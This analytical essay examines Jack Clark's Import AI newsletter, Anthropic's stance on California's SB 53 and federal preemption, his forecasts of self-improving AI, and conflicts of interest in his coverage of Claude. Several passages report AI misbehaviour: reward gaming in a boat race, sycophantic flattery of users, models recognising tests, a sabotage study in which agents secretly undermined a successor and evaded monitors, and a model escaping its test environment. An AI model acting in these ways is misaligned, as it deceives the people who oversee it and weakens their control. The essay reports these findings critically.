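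The two-year deadline belongs to a fictional character, but Clark's own timelines in 2025 were also short. The International Energy Agency had projected that global data centre capacity would grow from about 100 gigawatts to 225 in 2030. Clark thought this too conservative, and cited Anthropic's estimate that the US alone would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 to train frontier models. The estimate came from a lobbying document submitted to the White House. Clark named Anthropic but did not mention that he worked there. He concluded that the world was building the infrastructure for a superintelligence, but investors' spending can't really establish that, since they might be wrong.

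### SB 53 and the attempts to override it

California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to the bill he had vetoed, on 29 September 2025. The law applies to "frontier developers", those that have used or plan to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heavier duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

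These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it yearly. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside testing, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek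 up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law does not require any official to approve a model before its release.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. The company said it preferred federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. It also said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and would stop developers from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said that the previous year's bill had been too rigid, and that he did not want even an accusation of stifling competition.

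Federal politicians had already tried to stop such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In a December executive order, President Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and it generally takes an act of Congress for federal law to override state law on the same subject, which is called preemption.

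The 2026 proposals offered the states' supporters more in return for preemption. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That last power goes well beyond SB 53, the California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in force that November. SB 53 includes a clause giving way to any federal law that preempts it.

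Anthropic, as a company, supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium. Clark presumably agreed as its head of policy, but he did not mention the law or preemption in his best-known essay of the year, published two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53.

### "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear"

In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) printed a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He began with a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. When we turn on the light with AI, he said, we find real creatures. He said that some people want us to think they are only clothes, and that some are spending a great deal of money to persuade us. He argued that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that we can learn to live with it only if we admit that.

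Clark first pointed to what he had watched since 2012, as developers added data and computing power and got abilities that nobody had designed. This is why he described AI as something people grow. He saw no technical obstacle ahead. Anthropic's latest model, Sonnet 4.5, was excellent at programming and at long tasks. Tests also showed a jump in its situational awareness, meaning it sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system. Clark compared this to a hammer coming off the production line and remarking that it is a hammer.

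In a preamble, Clark said his argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious, because such behaviour is a symptom of something complex that developers can't fully explain or predict. A more practical worry is that a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, making the test a poorer guide to how the model will behave elsewhere. Clark departed partly from his preamble later in the talk, when he called the systems "increasingly self-aware" and reasoned that they would therefore surely come to think about how they want their successors to be. A system could act as if it knows it is a tool without having any wishes about its successor.

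Clark's next example dates from December 2016, when he and Amodei were at OpenAI and wrote a blog post about a boat-racing game. They had rewarded an AI agent for points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, it found a spot where it could hit the same high-scoring target repeatedly, and drove in circles there, crashing into walls and catching fire, without finishing. Clark wrote that a language model rewarded for being helpful in conversation is no different.

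A study later in the issue supports him better than the talk does. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People who received the flattering answers rated them about 9% higher in quality and became less willing to repair the quarrel they had asked about. A developer who trains a model on users' approval therefore rewards something close to helpfulness but different from it, much as the boat was rewarded for points. Flattery is harder to notice than the boat's failure, because the boat was visibly on fire.

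Clark's other fear was that AI would start designing its successors. He wrote that tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code were speeding up developers and writing meaningful parts of the software that would train later models. He called this "AI that improves bits of the next AI", which was not yet self-improving AI. A few years earlier AI had been useless for this work, and he asked where it would be in another year or two.

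Toward the end of the talk, Clark told his audience to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers and more time listening to unions, religious leaders and others. He recalled a schoolteacher related to his wife who dreamed of honking and screaming at a stationary robot car. He also asked the public to make demands of companies like his. People worried about jobs, he said, should "force us to share economic data", and those worried about children should force companies to monitor harms to mental health and publish the results. Those worried about misaligned AI should demand details about misalignment. He expected a crisis that would allow politicians to do far more, and wanted the disclosure rules in place first.

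SB 53 covers only part of the last demand. Companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the incident reports they file are exempt from California's public records law, and the public gets an anonymised annual summary. The law requires nothing on jobs or users' mental health.

### Sacks's charge

On 14 October, the day after the issue came out, David Sacks replied to Clark's post about it on X. Sacks was a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

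Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei (2025) published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which did not name Sacks. Amodei praised Vice President Vance's remarks on AI, listed the company's work with the government, and replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted that he also found it necessary to deny that Anthropic's models were politically biased, another of Sacks's complaints.

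Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman's venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Hoffman defended how Anthropic deploys AI but did not address the charge about lobbying. Without responding to that defense, Sacks called Hoffman a funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump.

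The first of the three parts of Sacks's charge, that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation, overstates the company's role. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects including deepfakes and hiring. The analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature (2025) lists advocacy groups, including Economic Security California Action and Encode, as the bill's sponsors, but not Anthropic. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January and added the transparency rules after a working group appointed by Newsom recommended that approach. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the Assembly last amended it. The company did have some influence, since it had welcomed the working group's emphasis on transparency at the draft stage, and Nolan describes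 it as the only major AI laboratory to back the bill. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made the more plausible complaint that safety advocates were using one state to set rules for the whole country.

SB 53 seems to do little harm to startups. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take some 70 million hours to perform that many, which costs around $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can afford this but earns less than $500 million a year has to publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but it is exempt from the law's civil penalties for disclosure failures. A startup that adapts someone else's large model is not covered unless it uses that much computing power itself. Sacks has a better argument about how the law could change. California must review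 its definitions every year, and the law says that smaller developers may need regulating later. Clark had argued in 2024 that governments rarely give up powers once they have them.

The claim that the fear is a tactic is harder to support because Clark published the boat example more than four years before Anthropic existed and helped OpenAI warn about GPT-2 in 2019. The technology journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also cited the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but called the company's mission hypocritical, because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem while building the technology it warns about.

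Shapira's version is harder to answer than Sacks's, because Clark can believe every word of the talk and Anthropic can still profit from it. A company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals gains when customers and politicians worry about carelessness. Disclosure rules burden it less than a rival with nothing to disclose, and export controls hold back the Chinese developers who undercut its prices. In December Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company had said in September that it already did most of what the law required, so this presumably took little extra work.

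## Forecasts of self-building AI, coverage of Claude and the conflict-of-interest charge, 2026

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic made Clark its head of public benefit and put him in charge of a new research unit, the Anthropic Institute. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), the Institute combined three existing teams. One, the Frontier Red Team, had used Claude to look for security flaws in the Firefox browser and then tested whether Claude could exploit them. The other two study how people use AI and how it affects jobs and the economy. Sarah Heck took over as head of public policy, so Clark no longer ran the company's lobbying.

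Anthropic promised that the Institute would report candidly on what the company was learning, using information that only the builders of frontier models have. In 2021 Clark had wanted governments to collect such information themselves, but the Institute's publications are still a company's account.

### A date for self-building AI

In issue 455, Clark put the chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor, with no human involved, at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* noted that he built his case mainly on benchmark trends, including scores on the programming test SWE-Bench.

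Clark later wrote in *Import AI 458* that he had gathered some of the material by having an AI system pull every item that looked like AI research and development from his own archive. This saved him a lot of time, but some of the evidence therefore came from papers he had already found striking enough to cover, so tests on which scores barely moved were less likely to be included.

Even a fair sample of benchmarks would not show that AI can build its successor alone, because AI could be good at many parts of research and still need people for one essential part. Clark thought this part might be creativity, by which he meant ideas that change how a whole field works.

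In the summer, Clark covered an attempt to test this in *Import AI 467*. Researchers took two papers that their authors had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked the original authors to grade the results as they would any submission. The authors rejected both. Claude had solved the engineering problems, but it settled on an approach too early, struggled to abandon it when it failed, and contributed nothing new. Clark called this a "somewhat bearish signal" for short timelines, although two papers are a very small sample.

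In October Clark moved his forecast the other way, to an earlier date. TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, compares AI systems with 24 experts on eight tasks typical of frontier AI development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The researchers equate its margin to having 2.3 times as much computing power, though that estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. Clark wrote in issue 476 that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027, rather than in 2028 as he had thought before. He did not give a new probability.

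TasteVal doesn't really address the gap that had worried Clark. P-Zero defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but the test sets the problem in advance and measures only the other two. Clark also pointed to the year's breakthroughs in mathematics, which are better evidence of creativity, but he had written in the summer that it remained to be seen whether AI could come up with its own questions even there.

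Clark also had evidence that outsiders could not collect, reporting in issue 460 that Anthropic was merging eight times as much code into its software in 2026 as it had in 2021–2024. He took this as a sign that a weaker form of self-improvement had started, in which AI speeds up the laboratory that builds it. "Is any of this conclusive? No," he wrote. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and he didn't separate the effect of Claude from the effect of hiring.

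### From Oxford to "pacing"

Issue 458 is mostly a lecture Clark gave at Oxford on 20 May. He told the audience that they could either explore the future or "retreat from the present", meaning ignore what AI was becoming. As evidence that progress would continue, he cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 40 benchmarks, and the hundreds of billions of dollars companies were spending on computing power. He also said that when he returned to Anthropic from paternity leave in late February, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were supervising Claude instead.

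Clark then challenged listeners to tell him "how the world stays normal". This puts the burden of proof on sceptics. It also conflates expecting AI to change a great deal with accepting his timetable, in which people and an AI system make a Nobel-winning discovery in April 2027 and AI can design its own successors in December 2028. His first prediction, for November 2026, was that AI would be good enough at biology to matter for both science and bioweapons. That prediction was almost certain to come true, since OpenAI's o3 had already outscored expert virologists on practical questions in 2025.

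He also told the audience that one could imagine plausible ways for AI to kill everyone, and that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think that building it carried no risk. He said it would probably be good if the world could slow down "elegantly", but that companies and countries were racing each other because nobody had coordinated a slowdown. This was more favourable to a slowdown than his position in 2024, when he opposed a worldwide halt.

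Clark returned to the subject in issue 467, when he discussed a statement signed by about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Clark called this a "giant collective action problem", in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who held back alone would lose. He added that some levels of intelligence might, for now, be too dangerous to pursue. He described slowing down in similar terms, as a collective action problem, in September.

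The signatures are some evidence that people in the industry would accept a shared limit. They don't show that any company would accept a particular limit, or that the tools can be built. The view that no company can usefully stop alone is also comfortable for an AI company, because it removes the blame for carrying on.

In issue 473 Clark covered a research agenda that makes the practical difficulty clearer. Governments can monitor or tax chips because a chip that one company is using is not available to another. Model weights and training methods are harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them cheaply. The agenda also listed arguments against pacing, including that governments find it hard to undo bad rules, with nuclear power as the example. Clark had made the same argument two years earlier. He now expected some kind of pacing anyway, and wanted governments to have "scalpels"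 ready so they would not use something cruder.

### Telling the IMF that the singularity has begun

In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) printed the Per Jacobsson lecture he had given on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity had begun, by which he meant a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up.

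His best evidence was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers reviewed its mistakes, the model kept marking some of the official answers as wrong. The experts rechecked their calculations and found subtle errors in several. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. Clark also cited FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which the best score had risen from 2% to 94% in less than two years.

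These results show that AI can do expert scientific work. But the singularity, as Clark defined it, concerns the speed of science as a whole, which he did not measure. He started from the economists' finding that new ideas take more and more researchers to produce, and he did not show that this had reversed. Mathematics fits his claim best, because people were struggling to digest the proofs. Other sciences may take longer because, as Clark warned in his lecture, there were too few laboratories to test what AI would propose, and many new drugs would be of little use if only a handful could go through trials.

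He also said that, in Anthropic's modelling, US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI became able to do a broad range of tasks and spread quickly, though he admitted that this sounded outlandish. US output was about $31 trillion in 2025, so the figure implies growth of a little over 7% a year. Clark did not specify whether the figure was adjusted for inflation. Growth that fast would be extraordinary after inflation but less so before it, since ordinary growth of about 5% a year before inflation would already bring output to $39 trillion.

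The lecture was mainly about benefits, and Clark promised readers more on the risks in later issues. He told the audience that developers should go slowly and that the world would need "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies building it, but he did not propose any particular rule.

### How Clark covers Claude

Clark wrote little about Anthropic's models at first, and left the first Claude out of his issue on GPT-4. A year later, in March 2024, he put Claude 3 in the headline of issue 364. In 2025, he led issue 414 with a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at steering others towards answers, whether right or wrong. By 2026, Claude appeared in most issues.

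Clark also covered Anthropic's own research, sometimes generously. In issue 466 he described Project Fetch, in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to get a four-legged robot to do a series of tasks. It failed one task and finished the rest in under ten minutes. The previous August, people working with an older Claude had taken 181 minutes. In the heading, Clark called the new result 20 times faster than the human record, although the human time was for the whole set. He reported the failed task in the text.

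He was less consistent about Anthropic's safety research. In his Oxford lecture he described an experiment in which one person directed nine AI agents doing alignment research, and said he expected this to be "the new normal". The lecture presented the experiment as a success but left out a limitation that he mentioned in issue 467. Without a person to point them in particularly good directions, the agents did not explore enough creative ideas to improve results dramatically.

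Clark names his employer on the newsletter's "About" page, but within the issues his practice varies:

- In issue 458 (May 2026), he called Anthropic "the AI company that I am a cofounder of", at the start of the lecture's second part.
- In issue 459, a few weeks later, he covered a paper on measuring the AI economy and added a disclaimer at the end. It explains that one author, Anton Korinek, is "affiliated with Anthropic" but did most of the research before joining. Clark did not mention that Korinek had joined the Institute that Clark runs.
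- In issue 460 (early summer), he wrote that he had spent "the last few months at Anthropic" compiling the figures on code. This is in the body of the item.
- In issue 465 (July), he compared a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Anthropic's, which he called "somewhat toothier". He did not mention his job.
- In issue 480 (autumn), he reported that a startup had used "a non-public Anthropic model" to prove a conjecture in quantum computing, and called the result a taste of the singularity. Again he did not mention his job.

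In issues 481 and 482, also from autumn 2026, a Claude model ranks at or near the top in four of the nine news items.

| Issue | Test | Claude's result | Finding unfavourable to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481 | FrontierML: spending money to train models | Opus 5.5 was the best AI system | It did worse than a human researcher |
| 481 | RSI Control Arena: secretly sabotaging a successor | Opus 5 was one of the two strongest saboteurs | It planted the sabotage in about half its runs |
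| 482 | AscendGYM: speeding up software for Huawei chips | Opus 5 came first | It used more tokens than GPT-5.6 |
| 482 | SciResearch-Eval: taking measurements with a faulty simulator | Fable 5.2 was one of two models reliable at default settings | The Claude 5.5 models coped only at their highest reasoning setting |

Clark did not state his affiliation anywhere in the two issues, but he reported something unfavourable in each of the four items. The most serious was Scale AI's sabotage study, which gave each AI agent an ordinary job in training a new model, along with a secret harmful task. Monitors set to raise few false alarms caught only 56–81% of the successful attacks. Clark concluded that people needed to invest more in overseeing such systems.

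Two issues can show that Clark does not routinely disclose his job, but not that he favours Claude when choosing what to cover. Showing favouritism would require comparing his choices with all the benchmarks he could have covered. Claude models were among the strongest available, so a neutral editor's selection would often have had them near the top too. In neighbouring issues he also covered tests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won, including one on visual reasoning and one on acting in real time, and his main example at the IMF was an OpenAI model.

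### The conflict of interest

The question of Clark's financial interest became more pressing on 26 October, when Anthropic filed to go public. Fortune reported that the seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that they jointly control a share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, which they can keep after giving the equity away. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation of what Clark writes, but he still has a stake and a good deal of power that both depend on the company's success.

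Nine days before the filing, Clark told bankers and finance officials in his IMF lecture that AI was about to transform the economy and that countries should build the infrastructure for it. He had been urging governments to build data centres for about ten years, so the filing does not explain the advice, but Anthropic would benefit if his audience followed it. Clark said in the lecture that he had co-founded the company. He did not mention the filing in the next five issues of the newsletter, possibly because US securities rules restrict what a company's insiders can say around a share offering.

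His warnings can also work as advertising. When Clark reports that Claude can sabotage its successor without setting off the monitors, customers learn that Claude can handle long, complicated work. He can't easily avoid this, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it worth buying. He could reduce the problem by adding a line about his job to such items, which would take very little effort.

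David Sacks accused Clark by name of "regulatory capture" in October 2025. According to Axios, he used the phrase again in late 2026 about legislation that Amodei had outlined in November. Amodei's plan includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Sacks's criticism is about Anthropic's lobbying, and applying it to the newsletter would take separate evidence.

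The opposite complaint is that Anthropic's proposals are far too weak for what its founders say they fear. A delay of 60 to 90 days would not satisfy MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt. In issue 475, Clark covered a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity on voluntary commitments that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had agreed with the Trump administration. Of 2,498 Americans, 61% thought the agreement was "not enough". Clark named Anthropic as a party to it and called the gap between voters and politicians unstable.

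Clark's own statements best support this complaint. In issue 461 he wrote that AI developers needed better alignment techniques before recursive self-improvement, or they would be "rolling very scary dice". Yet he had told his Oxford audience that one of the largest tasks at Anthropic was working out how people could "productively get out of the way" of its AI systems, because people often slowed them down. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic removes people only from work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to catch, but Clark did not say that it did this.

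In Clark's defence, anyone can look up who employs him. His job gives him information an independent writer would not have, such as the figures on Anthropic's code, though readers have to take his word for them. He also publishes evidence against his own forecasts, as he did with the two rejected papers, and gives competitors credit. When OpenAI described how one of its unreleased models had broken out of its test environment, he praised the company's "laudable candor".

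Clark gave his own answer in the note introducing the IMF lecture. He described himself as a narrator of what is happening in AI, an agent behind it, and a translator between communities, and wrote that he was trying to be truthful and "clear about my own culpability". That is franker than a standard disclosure, which would name his employer but not his share of the responsibility. But it appears in only one issue, so a reader who started with issue 480, which reported a proof by an unreleased Anthropic model, would not have seen it.
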